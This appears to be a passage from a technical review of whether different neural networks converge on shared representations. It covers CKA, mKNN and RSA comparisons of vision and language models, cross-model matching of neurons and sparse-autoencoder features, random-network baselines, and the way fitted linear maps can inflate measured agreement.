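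The same objection applies partly to the gallery experiment. In a parallel test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, CKA and RSA also stayed level as the gallery grew, so adding candidates did not remove the structure that the models share. The extra candidates revealed a limit that already existed, and the same-input pairs show that models can do much better at that level of detail.

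### Newer models and longer captions

If capable models were converging, the language models released since the original study should agree with vision models even more than earlier ones did. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating test scores to image-text mKNN in 19 older language models, then checked whether it predicted the agreement of 36 newer ones, including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

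The trend line predicted the newer models' agreement moderately well on two tests close to next-word prediction. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, it did worse than guessing their average, because agreement had levelled off. When agreement was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA, the trend did not continue on any of the six tests. Splitting the newer models into those with only basic training and those trained further as assistants did not restore the trend.

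This comparison kept the vision model fixed, which may limit how much any language model can agree with it. All four sizes of DINOv2 showed the same levelling-off, but the study did not improve the language and vision models together. The language models were also all open-weight, with at most 70 billion parameters, well short of the strongest systems of 2026.

The captions could also limit agreement, since they may omit details that a vision model can detect, such as a car's pose. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash describe images at lengths from under 15 words to more than 1,000. Image-text agreement rose with description length until about 100 to 250 words, then leveled off. In the million-image gallery, 500-word descriptions raised the mKNN scores, but the scores still fell as the gallery grew.

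With ImageNet images and long descriptions, the researchers compared image-text agreement with the agreement between vision models. Image-text agreement was 83% to 92% as high by CKA, but only 51% to 58% as high by RSA. To explain the gap, they reduced each model's representations to the directions along which they vary most. With only the top three directions, the RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75. With all directions, it fell to 0.55, while the RSA between two vision models or two language models barely fell. CKA gives those three directions about 80% of its weight, so disagreement in the rest has little effect on the score.

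From this, Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. One of their results doesn't fit this conclusion well. When they calculated RSA separately within each ImageNet class, so that the models had to rank, for example, one beagle photograph against another, image-text agreement reached 77% to 85% of the vision ceiling. Between class averages, image-text agreement was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 agreement between the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the ceiling, image and text models therefore agreed about as well on fine distinctions within a class as on broad ones between classes. This is probably because vision models agree less with each other about details, which lowers the ceiling. The gallery experiment remains the clearer evidence that fine agreement is missing.

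### Which items are related, and how far apart they are

You et al. point out that mKNN and CKA, two measures of what models share, differ both in scale (mKNN is local, CKA is global) and in whether they take distances into account, so either difference could be responsible when their results differ.

To separate them, they needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs to each other. A tree over n inputs has n − 1 links. The spanning-tree overlap (which the researchers call H₀ skeleton overlap) is the share of those links that two models have in common:

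overlap = |T_A ∩ T_B| / (n − 1)

T_A and T_B are the sets of links in the two trees. Suppose model A places cat, dog, car and truck along a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7. Its tree links cat to dog, dog to car and car to truck. Model B places them at 0, 2, 20 and 23. Its tree has the same three links, so the overlap is 1, even though the gap between the animals and the vehicles is far larger in B. Model C is like A but with the positions of cat and dog swapped. It links cat to car instead of dog to car, so its overlap with A is 2/3.

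You et al. calculated this for the 204 pairs of vision and language models that Gröger et al. had tested, using the same 1,024 images and captions. After calibration, every pair shared more links than expected by chance. Larger language models in a family generally shared more links.

They then gave less credit for a shared neighbour or link if the models disagreed about its length. After scaling each model's distances to a common size, they multiplied each match by

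weight = exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ )

Here d_A and d_B are the two models' distances for the same pair of inputs, and τ sets the tolerance. The table shows what remained of each score and how strongly it still rose with language model size. The second column is a worked example.

| Tolerance τ | Weight if the distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept | Correlation with language model size (neighbours / tree) |
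|---|---|---|---|---|
| distances ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 / 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 / 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 / 0.35 |

A stricter test lowers any score, as You and colleagues acknowledge, so the falling percentages are weak evidence on their own. The last column matters more. Larger language models share more relations with vision models, but the advantage of size shrinks when distances must also match. This happened with both neighbours and the tree, and again when videos replaced images.

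The models still agree loosely on distances. Assuming that small mismatches are more common than large ones, a rough calculation from the percentages in the table suggests that the models' distances for a shared pair differ by 15% to 20% on average. The lower rows require a precision that would be surprising in any two networks with different inputs.

The tree is also less global than it sounds. It always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to reach the input. Each of these links can join at most two inputs to their nearest neighbours, so they make up at least 512 of the tree's 1,023 links. You et al. note that individual links may be short, and argue that the tree is global because it must also bridge separate clusters. It must, but only a minority of its links are needed for this. Part of the correlation they report between tree overlap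 and mKNN (0.97 across the 204 pairs) therefore probably comes from how the two measures are defined.

### Can these findings all be right?

The measurements are compatible. A stronger language model can share more of the closest 1% of neighbours with a vision model than a weaker one does, but match its distances only loosely and share hardly any neighbours with it in a much larger gallery.

The conflict is over what "local" means in Gröger et al.'s Aristotelian hypothesis. If a neighbourhood is the closest 1% of a collection, the hypothesis survives Koepke et al.'s test, but only as a claim about fairly broad categories. If a neighbourhood is the most similar items among millions, image-text pairs do not support the hypothesis. The tree results have the same problem. You et al. built their trees from 1,024 inputs, and much of any tree consists of nearest-neighbour links, so the overlap between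 models' trees would probably collapse with millions of inputs too.

Koepke and colleagues suggest that the neighbour agreement (measured by mKNN) that survived calibration and the global agreement (measured by CKA) that weakened both reflect the same coarse overlap. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by their own analysis CKA depends mostly on coarse structure, yet its trend weakened and mKNN's did not. The distinction between relations and distances explains this better. Shi and colleagues' objection that calibration can remove a real trend from CKA might also explain it better.

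The word "converge" is also disputed, because agreement rises with ability across the 204 pairs but may not keep rising in newer models. A paper that reports mKNN should give the gallery size as well as the value of k, and ideally vary both.

### Pairs of language models

Two language models can agree on much finer distinctions than an image model and a language model can. Besides testing the two OpenLLaMA sizes, Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from several families the long descriptions of ImageNet photographs. Within a single class, the distances between descriptions fell in almost the same order in each model, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. If one beagle's description was closer to a second beagle's than to a third's in one model, the same was usually true in the others.

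This is the finest agreement that any of these studies found, but the models were reading exactly the same words about the same beagles, all written in one style by one captioning system. On the original, much shorter Wikipedia captions, one pair of language models from different families had an overall RSA of only 0.75, compared with 0.92 to 0.99 for pairs reading the long descriptions. Koepke and colleagues attribute this to noise in the captions. It could also mean that models diverge when the text leaves more for them to fill in.

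*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 open-weight language models from five developers on 2,048 web texts, mostly news. For every pair of layers, it measured how many of each text's 10 nearest neighbours the two layers shared (mKNN with k = 10). A layer in one model tended to share the most neighbours with the layer at the same relative depth in another, and this pattern was statistically significant for every pair of models. The neighbours changed from early layers to late ones, so a single obvious similarity between the texts cannot explain the agreement at every depth.

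In an example from Wolfram and Schein, layer 10 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B agreed on seven of the ten nearest neighbours of an article about ice climbing. These included reports about American politics, a Swedish court case and a quiz about a baking programme. Many of the texts ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. The researchers represented each text by its last token, which would make a closing line especially influential. Deeper in the models, the neighbours were completely different, but the two models still agreed on six of ten, for no reason the researchers could identify.

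Wolfram and Schein think the Twitter line does not explain the result away, because it leaves open why two separately trained models would focus on the same superficial property. The obvious candidate explanation is that both learned from web pages full of such lines. Seven shared neighbours out of ten is a very high score, but here it seems to come from a convention of web publishing.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2024) measured both broad and fine agreement among 19 embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors so that a search system can find relevant ones. CKA was high for most pairs of models. But when each model had to return the ten passages closest to a query, most pairs had a Jaccard similarity (the number of passages on both lists divided by the number on either) below 0.5. At 0.5, two lists of ten share between six and seven passages,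 so the models still agreed far more than image-text pairs do.

On a small collection of about 3,600 documents, the researchers repeated this comparison for every possible number of passages. Scores were often highest for the shortest lists, then dropped, then rose towards 1 as the lists grew to include everything. Which models looked most alike also changed with list length, and the families that CKA had identified appeared clearly only in long lists. Three models from different families were almost identical by CKA, which may well reflect a common origin.

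These models had further training for search, so they are an imperfect guide to the inner layers of ordinary language models. The gallery test of Koepke and colleagues uses ordinary models, but the two language models it compares come from the same family. A test of language models from different laboratories, with millions of texts and several values of k, would show how far their agreement extends when they have less in common.

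### "Vehicle" and the make of a car

The evidence that models share broad concepts such as "vehicle" is fairly good. Image and text models agree on the closest 1% of candidates in galleries of any size, and they arrange the averages of ImageNet classes in similar ways, even though their inputs are about as different as those of any models researchers can compare. Their agreement at this level is partial, though, and people chose both the pictures and the words.

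For narrow concepts, such as one make of car, the evidence comes almost entirely from pairs of language models, which are the least independent. Two language models might both distinguish two makes of hatchback because the cars really differ, or because both models learned from the same car reviews.

A narrow concept can be natural even if models disagree about it. In Koepke and colleagues' example, the vision model groups cars by pose and the language model groups them by make. On Boyd's account of natural kinds, make is the better candidate, because cars of one make share an engine, a shape and typical faults as a result of being produced in the same factories, while cars photographed from the same side have little else in common. The vision model would then be grouping cars mainly by the less natural property.

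## Matching individual neurons and features across models

CKA and mKNN compare how two models arrange whole sets of inputs, so they cannot show whether each model has a component for "vehicle" or whether those components correspond. To check this, researchers have to compare individual neurons or SAE features across the models.

Researchers usually match neurons and features across models by what they respond to. If a neuron in one model and a neuron in another are active on the same words throughout a long text, they probably detect something similar.

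### The usual procedure

Most studies follow roughly these steps:

1. Run the same text through both models and record how active every neuron or feature is on every token.
2. For each feature in model A, calculate the correlation between its activity and that of every feature in model B.
3. Pair it with the feature in B that has the highest correlation.
4. Discard pairs that look unreliable.
5. Compare the remaining pairs with random pairs.

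The correlation is 1 if the two features' strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose a text has six tokens, and a feature in model A is active only on the fifth, "Paris". A feature in model B that is also active only on "Paris" has a correlation of 1 with it, even if it is much weaker. If B's feature is equally active on "Paris" and the second token, "cat", the correlation drops to 0.63.

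Correlation also drops when two dictionaries divide the same subject differently. If model A has one feature for base64 strings and model B has three, each covering a third of the strings, A's feature has a correlation of only about 0.58 with each of B's, even though the two models may encode the same information about base64.

The first step requires both models to split text into the same tokens, because otherwise they have no shared positions to correlate over. Lan and colleagues therefore compared only models that share a tokenizer. They also tried pairing features by meaning, which would avoid this restriction, but it worked only for some examples.

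The third step always produces a match, even a poor one, so a reported match is only as reliable as the filter and baseline applied afterward.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied this method to single neurons under deliberately favourable conditions. They used five GPT-2 models that differed only in random seed. For each neuron in the first model, they found the most correlated neuron in each of the other four over 100 million tokens, then averaged the four correlations.

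Gurnee and colleagues used a baseline to test whether individual neurons matter. They randomly mixed the neurons of each layer, so that each new unit was a weighted sum of all the old ones, and repeated the search. If the networks shared only a general space and not particular neurons, the mixed units would match as well as the real ones. The researchers subtracted the baseline score from the real score and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

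In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed the threshold, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% for Pythia-160M, one of a family of open research models, and 4.16% for the small GPT-2, which surprised the researchers. They acknowledge that no principle determines the threshold. Neurons that matched well in one of the other versions usually matched well in all of them. On average, a neuron's best and worst correlations across the four differed by only 0.049.

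Universal neurons are mostly inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Some respond to a particular letter, one responds when the previous token contains a comma, and others track the position of a token in the text. One is active on medical writing such as research abstracts. Another lowers the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Gurnee and colleagues also identified some universal neurons by changing their activity and observing the effect on the model's output.

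Most of these examples concern the form of text more than its subject matter. Medical writing is closer to a natural concept, although a neuron could detect it from vocabulary and layout alone. Because these models were also trained on the same text, the study is weak evidence about the world, even where the matches are excellent.

The low percentages are not strong evidence against shared concepts either, because two training runs can mix the same concepts differently across their neurons. SAE features should therefore match better than neurons do.

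### Features in a transformer and in Mamba

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a similar-sized Mamba model. Mamba updates an internal state with each token, while a transformer accesses earlier tokens directly. The two models have different developers, but they use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text collection, the Pile.

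The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, 12 layers in Pythia and 24 in Mamba. They ran one million tokens of web text through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature most correlated with it. To interpret the result, they repeated the comparison between two Pythia models with different seeds, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

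| What differs | Average correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| Only the SAEs' training runs | 0.81 |
| The model's seed, and the SAEs | 0.76 |
| The architecture, and everything above | 0.74 |

The correlation between individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba was close to zero. But the average correlation between features was only 0.02 lower across the two architectures than between two seeds of one architecture, and more than 60% of Pythia features had almost the same correlation in both comparisons. A Pythia feature's best match in Mamba also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in layer 4 of Pythia usually matched one near layer 8 of Mamba. The researchers repeated the experiment with RWKV, another alternative to the transformer, and report that the results support the same conclusions.

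This is good evidence that the transformer design does not explain the shared features. The shared text and tokenizer still might, and they matter most for the pairs that match best. More than 30% of Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with a Mamba feature, and the features in such pairs that Wang and colleagues inspected were typically active on single tokens, such as a word ending, a punctuation mark or a digit. Any model that uses the same tokenizer receives these tokens as single units, so finding a word-ending detector in two models can show little more than that they share a tokenizer.

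Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. These lower scores may understate the agreement, because two features can respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different examples. Two features for legal disputes, for instance, might both respond to court reports, one more strongly to divorce and the other to fraud. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of each feature from its ten strongest examples, and the simpler features matched better. Pairs with a correlation below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning.

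The features that would matter most for natural concepts are therefore in the range where correlation is hardest to interpret. Two features with a correlation of 0.5 could represent the same concept with different emphasis or two overlapping concepts, and only looking at the examples can show which.

### Relations between paired features

Lan and colleagues also asked whether paired features have the same relations to each other in both models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close in model A, their partners in model B should be close too. The features' activity alone is not enough to show this, so the researchers compared the paired features' decoder vectors, the directions that the SAEs assign to them.

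The comparison used two measures. The first, singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), reduces each set of vectors to its main directions, finds the weighted sums that correlate best across the two sets, and averages those correlations. It is closely related to mean canonical correlation and ignores linear distortions such as stretching. The second is RSA, computed here over features instead of inputs.

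The strongest published example compares Google's Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with 16,384 features each and 22,500 tokens of web text. Between layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger one, SVCCA was 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. RSA was 0.195, against 0.0004 for random pairs. So the two sets of feature directions were fairly close to linear transformations of each other, but the distances between directions in one set agreed only weakly with those in the other.

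The RSA scores may be low partly because of how RSA measures similarity. The smaller model's layer has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large, unrelated unit vectors are almost orthogonal, so nearly all of the distances between them are between 1.37 and 1.46. Because RSA ranks these distances, tiny differences can dominate the score even if the two models agree on which few features are close together.

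### What the filters remove

The SVCCA score of 0.70 applies only to the pairs left after filtering. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs whose strongest tokens included punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs that shared no keyword among their five strongest tokens, and pairs in which several features had the same partner. Across their main experiments, 10% to 30% of pairs remained, typically about 20%.

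In one comparison, layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M each had an SAE with 32,768 features. Pairing features across the two models and removing the pairs that did not stand for recognisable concepts left 8,170 pairs. Removing duplicate partners left 4,796, or about 15% of the 32,768.

Lan and colleagues dropped punctuation because correlation could pair features that represent different things but are active on the same kind of token. A token's representation can gather information about the words before it, so a feature that is active on an exclamation mark after a name may represent names, while one that is active on an exclamation mark after "ate" may represent food. With little text, correlation may not be able to distinguish the two.

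The filters also make a large difference to the score. For two SAEs, both trained on a small language model of children's stories, SVCCA rose from 0.73 to 0.94 when the researchers removed pairs that were active on full stops and padding. Removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens instead left it at 0.73. For one pair of Pythia layers, removing duplicate partners raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35.

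Removing bad pairings is reasonable, but the score doesn't show how many of the discarded features had a true partner that the method missed and how many had none. A statement such as "Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have similar feature spaces" should therefore be narrowed to say that a minority of their features, selected because they pair well, are related to each other in similar ways in both models.

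### Groups of related features

Lan and colleagues also tested groups of features that share a topic, such as countries or emotions. They had GPT-4 list keywords for each topic, edited the lists by hand, and collected the paired features for which the tokens that activated them most strongly included a keyword. The results for layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M follow.

| Topic | Paired features | SVCCA | SVCCA after shuffling the pairs | RSA |
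|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

All of these scores are higher than those for shuffled pairs, which average near zero for RSA. The shuffled scores rise down the table because smaller groups have a higher chance level. The result for countries did not hold between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B. SVCCA there was 0.39 for 21 features, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the difference was not statistically significant.

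The topic labels are rough. Among the 24 emotion features in the smaller Pythia model, the most common keywords were "free" and "pain", with four features each. "Free" probably has more to do with prices and liberty than with feelings. So the high score for emotions is evidence that the two models arrange a set of common words similarly, but only indirect evidence that they share a concept of emotion.

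The study compared different models only within one developer's family, so it tested for similarity across sizes and versions but not across developers. The pairs were two sizes of Pythia, two versions or sizes of Gemma, and two versions of Llama. The Llama comparison, between the assistant version of Llama 3 8B and the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B, gave the weakest result. Only 7% of feature pairs were kept, with an SVCCA of 0.3.

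### Matches that arise by chance

With many features and little text, some pairs will match perfectly by luck. Suppose model B has 16,384 features and the text has 22,500 tokens, as in the Gemma comparison, and suppose every feature is active on exactly one token, chosen at random. A feature in model A that is also active on only one token has a 1 in 22,500 chance of matching any given feature in B. The chance that at least one of the 16,384 matches is

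1 − (1 − 1/22,500)^16,384 ≈ 0.52

About half of these features would find a partner with a correlation of exactly 1, even though the models have nothing in common. The keyword filter might not help, because if the strongest tokens come from the same text, the two features automatically have the same top token.

Features that are active more often are much less likely to match well by chance. If every feature is active, with equal strength, on ten random tokens out of 22,500, a feature in A will almost always find a partner that shares one token with it, for a correlation of about 0.1. It has only about a 12% chance of finding one that shares two, for a correlation of about 0.2. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examined a GPT-2 SAE of the same dictionary size, in which even the less common kinds of feature were active on about 0.18% of tokens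 on average, which would be about 40 times in 22,500 tokens. But these averages don't show how rare the rarest features are, and those are the ones most likely to match well by chance.

Using more text does not remove the problem if the search also grows. Wang and colleagues used a million tokens, but they searched all 24 layers of Mamba, which have nearly 590,000 features in total. If each of these features were active on exactly one random token, a feature from the other model that was also active on only one token would have a perfect match about 45% of the time. Far fewer features are actually that rare, so the effect on the study's average is probably small.

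Chance matches cannot explain the SVCCA result for Gemma, because they would pair features with unrelated decoder vectors and so lower SVCCA, as random pairing did. Lan and colleagues also got similar scores for the Pythia models when they tripled the text to 90,000 tokens. Chance matches are a greater risk in studies that report only the correlations used to choose the pairs. Such studies can guard against them by pairing features on one half of the text and calculating the correlations on the other half, where a lucky match will almost certainly disappear.

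### What an untrained network would match

Shuffling pairs shows that the pairing contains information, but that information need not come from anything the models learned. When two networks receive the same text, some of their parts will be active at the same time whatever their weights are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes cases in which an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomised network.

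SAEs can find features that score as interpretable even in a model with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with randomised weights. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature, then scored how well the explanation could be used to recognise where the feature was active. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped. In a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, the scores were near chance.

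Features from randomised models tended to be active on one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues think that text may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, and that a random network may largely preserve it. For example, the word "serendipitous" appears rarely, and even a random network gives it a consistent representation that an SAE can pick out.

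Single-token features are also the ones Wang and colleagues found to match almost perfectly between Pythia and Mamba. Untrained versions of the two models might produce many of the same pairs. The study's comparisons do not rule this out, because individual neurons are a poor baseline for SAE features, which are more numerous and activate less often.

Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on the ordinary Pythia-70M with SAEs trained on a copy that kept its word vectors but had random weights elsewhere. The SVCCA and RSA scores were very low, and only about 1% of pairs passed the filters. They conclude that their method detects structure the model computes, not only the sparsity of text.

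The fair comparison for the 1% is 2% to 4%, not the usual 20%, which comes from SAEs of different quality. For the randomised comparison, Lan and colleagues trained their own SAEs on 100 million tokens, while the published SAEs in their main Pythia experiments were trained on about 8 billion. With their own SAEs, only 2% to 4% of pairs survived even between trained models.

Another limitation of this baseline is that it compares a trained network with an untrained one, which tests whether learned features resemble unlearned ones. Testing whether shared text produces the matches requires knowing how much two *untrained* networks resemble each other. If two untrained networks paired 15% of their features, then 20% between two trained ones would mean little, even if no untrained feature matched a trained one. A fairer null would train an SAE on each of two networks with different random weights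 and apply the same pairing and filters as in the main experiment.

A comparison with untrained networks would have to specify what "untrained" means. In the tests by Heap and colleagues, networks with random weights on the same scale as the trained ones behaved more like trained networks than Pythia did at its actual starting point. The comparison also would not remove every common cause, such as shared training data. Untrained networks have not learned the citation codes in the Pile, so a match between two trained models' features for "pone" would easily pass this test.

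Gerasimov and colleagues provide indirect evidence about what such a test would find. They trained many SAEs with different seeds on one randomly initialised GPT-2, and almost no features reappeared from seed to seed. On the trained GPT-2, many features reappeared nearly every time. This suggests that two untrained networks might share few features too. However, the study matched features by direction within a single network, and matching by activity is more lenient. Few features may have reappeared because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens while each SAE had 16,384 features, so different runs could have learned features for different tokens. Two such runs could still have many features that are active on overlapping text.

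### Two dictionaries for one model

The seed tests point to a more basic limit. If two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features, then SAEs trained on different models will differ at least as much, even if the models' internal representations are identical.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this limit in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. Since both SAEs describe the same model, their feature directions can be compared without any text. They paired the features using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when they compared encoder vectors as when they compared decoder vectors, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

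Only 30% of features were shared across seeds for SAEs with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. Smaller SAEs on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The shared proportion was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training.

The unshared features were often meaningful. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored well on a test of accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other SAE was active on characters inside longer words, so the second SAE apparently lacked the citation feature. If the two SAEs had come from different models, a researcher might have concluded that only one model represents these citations.

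Published percentages of shared features are hard to compare because researchers count differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the share of features that have any counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 and a stricter share that counts only features whose encoder and decoder pairings agree. It also ignores the sign of the similarity, so two features that point in opposite directions can count as a match.

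Each study must therefore measure the highest agreement its SAEs allow, as Wang and colleagues did. Their score of 0.74 between architectures is close to the 0.81 between two SAE runs on the same model, so most of the apparent disagreement between Pythia and Mamba probably comes from the SAEs. The 0.81 is compatible with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for the same Pythia model, because Wang and colleagues matched features by activity, allowed several features to have the same partner, searched all layers and used a type of SAE that depends less on its seed.

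Two SAEs can also agree because they started from the same random seed, regardless of the models they were trained on. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that its published Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 all started from the same seed. They suspect this is why another group found that features matched well between neighbouring layers. Lan and colleagues used these SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The shared seed may matter less there because the two models have layers of different widths, but repeating the comparison with different seeds would show whether it affected the results.

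Training a single dictionary on both models at once avoids the need to pair features afterwards, though it can create agreement of its own.

### Different features in the same subspace

To study the features that fail to reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on layer 7 of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature, how often another SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappeared at most 5% of the time. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. Training on ten times as many tokens (10 billion) still left about 8% unstable.

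The results depended heavily on the type of SAE. The original type penalises feature activity. TopK SAEs instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. The table compares the types at a similar number of active features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the model's representations that the SAE reproduces.

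| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |

Training an SAE with the activity penalty makes its features more reproducible, but the SAE then describes less of the model. Whether two models appear to share most of their features or only half may therefore depend on the penalty used to train their SAEs.

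Unstable features mostly respond to the surface of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations but in only 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Removing unstable features from the reconstruction damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The features most likely to reappear are also the more meaningful ones, which is encouraging for anyone looking for shared concepts. Detectors for whole words are also among the stable features, which fits with the strong matches that Wang and colleagues found for single-token features.

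Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they occupied much the same part of the representation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features described another SAE's unstable features almost as well as that SAE's own main directions did. This comparison matters because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the layer's, and two random regions of that size would also overlap considerably.

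Lan and colleagues mention earlier work that found features for the months of the year arranged in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. Suppose one SAE covers this circle with three features centred on January, May and September, and another uses March, July and November. Each feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as a match, even though both sets are equally correct descriptions of the same circle.

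Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial version of this situation with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the 80 almost every time, but their features for the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They note that this shows one way instability can arise and does not prove that it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

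If the same thing happens between models, two models could have identical representations of the calendar without any matching features. The pairing method of Lan and colleagues could miss this similarity, because features that fail to pair never reach the SVCCA step. In 2015, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in vision networks, where small groups of neurons corresponded even though single neurons did not.

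Training several SAEs on each model would help separate the two kinds of disagreement. Features that appear in every SAE for one model but in none for the other are good candidates for real differences between the models. For the rest, researchers can check whether a group of features in one model predicts a group in the other, without requiring individual features to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that pooling features from many runs and keeping the most stable ones can produce a dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations about as well as an ordinary one. Matching two such dictionaries would take more computation than matching two single SAEs, but the SAEs would cause fewer of the mismatches.

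## How alignment methods can produce the agreement they report

Matching two separately trained SAE dictionaries tends to understate what the models share, because such dictionaries differ even when trained on the same model. To avoid this, researchers can fit a map from one model's representations to the other's, or train a single dictionary on both models at once. Both methods adjust thousands or millions of parameters until the models appear to agree, so the fitting itself may produce some of the agreement.

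### A linear map can fit noise

The simplest map is linear. Researchers run n pieces of text through models A and B, and look for the matrix T and the offset c that make

x_B ≈ T x_A + c

as accurate as possible, by minimising the squared error (the method of least squares). Here x_A and x_B are the two models' representations of the same text. In model stitching, a map like this connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, as Lenc and Vedaldi did with vision networks in 2015, and the researchers check whether the combined model still works. They can also simply ask how well the map predicts model B. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in B's representations that the map reproduces. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than B's average.

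A straight line fits any two points perfectly, even if the points mean nothing. The same thing happens on a larger scale with thousands of dimensions. Suppose model A's layer has d neurons, and take one neuron in model B whose activations are pure noise. After we subtract their average, the activations on the n texts can vary in n − 1 independent ways. The map has d weights to adjust for this neuron, which is enough to reproduce d of those ways exactly. Noise spreads its variation evenly over all of them, so on average the map scores

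R² = d / (n − 1)

When a linear regression predicts a neuron in model B from d unrelated neurons in model A, its expected R² on the n inputs used to fit it is d / (n − 1). For a line through two points, this is 1 / 1 = 1. For d = 4,096 and n = 5,000, it is 4,096 / 4,999, or about 0.82. Every neuron in model B has its own weights, so the whole layer also scores about 0.82, however wide it is, and two models with nothing in common would appear to share most of their variation.

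Fitting the map also inflates the score when the two models' representations really are related. If the map scored 0.90 on these 5,000 texts, the standard correction for the number of weights would lower the score to about 0.45.

More text lowers the score that noise would get, to only 0.04 with 100,000 inputs. But the formula assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring tokens in an article have similar representations, so 100,000 tokens from 200 articles amount to far fewer independent inputs.

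### Held-out text, shuffled pairs and limited maps

The remedy is to score the map on text that was not used to fit it. A map fitted to noise then fails badly. In the example with 5,000 texts, if model A's representations are normally distributed, the map's squared error on new text is about 5.5 times the variance it is meant to predict, for an R² of about −4.5. The new text should come from different documents. If researchers hold out random tokens instead, most of them will have close neighbours in the fitting data, and the map can predict them well even if it does not generalize to other documents.

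Researchers can also calibrate a learned map's score by shuffling the pairs, so that each of A's vectors goes with B's vector for some other text, and then fitting the map again. The refitting is essential. In our noise example, where the models are unrelated, a map refitted to the shuffled pairs would still score 0.82. If researchers instead scored the old map on the shuffled pairs, R² would fall from 0.82 to about −0.82, which could be mistaken for strong evidence that the original pairing mattered.

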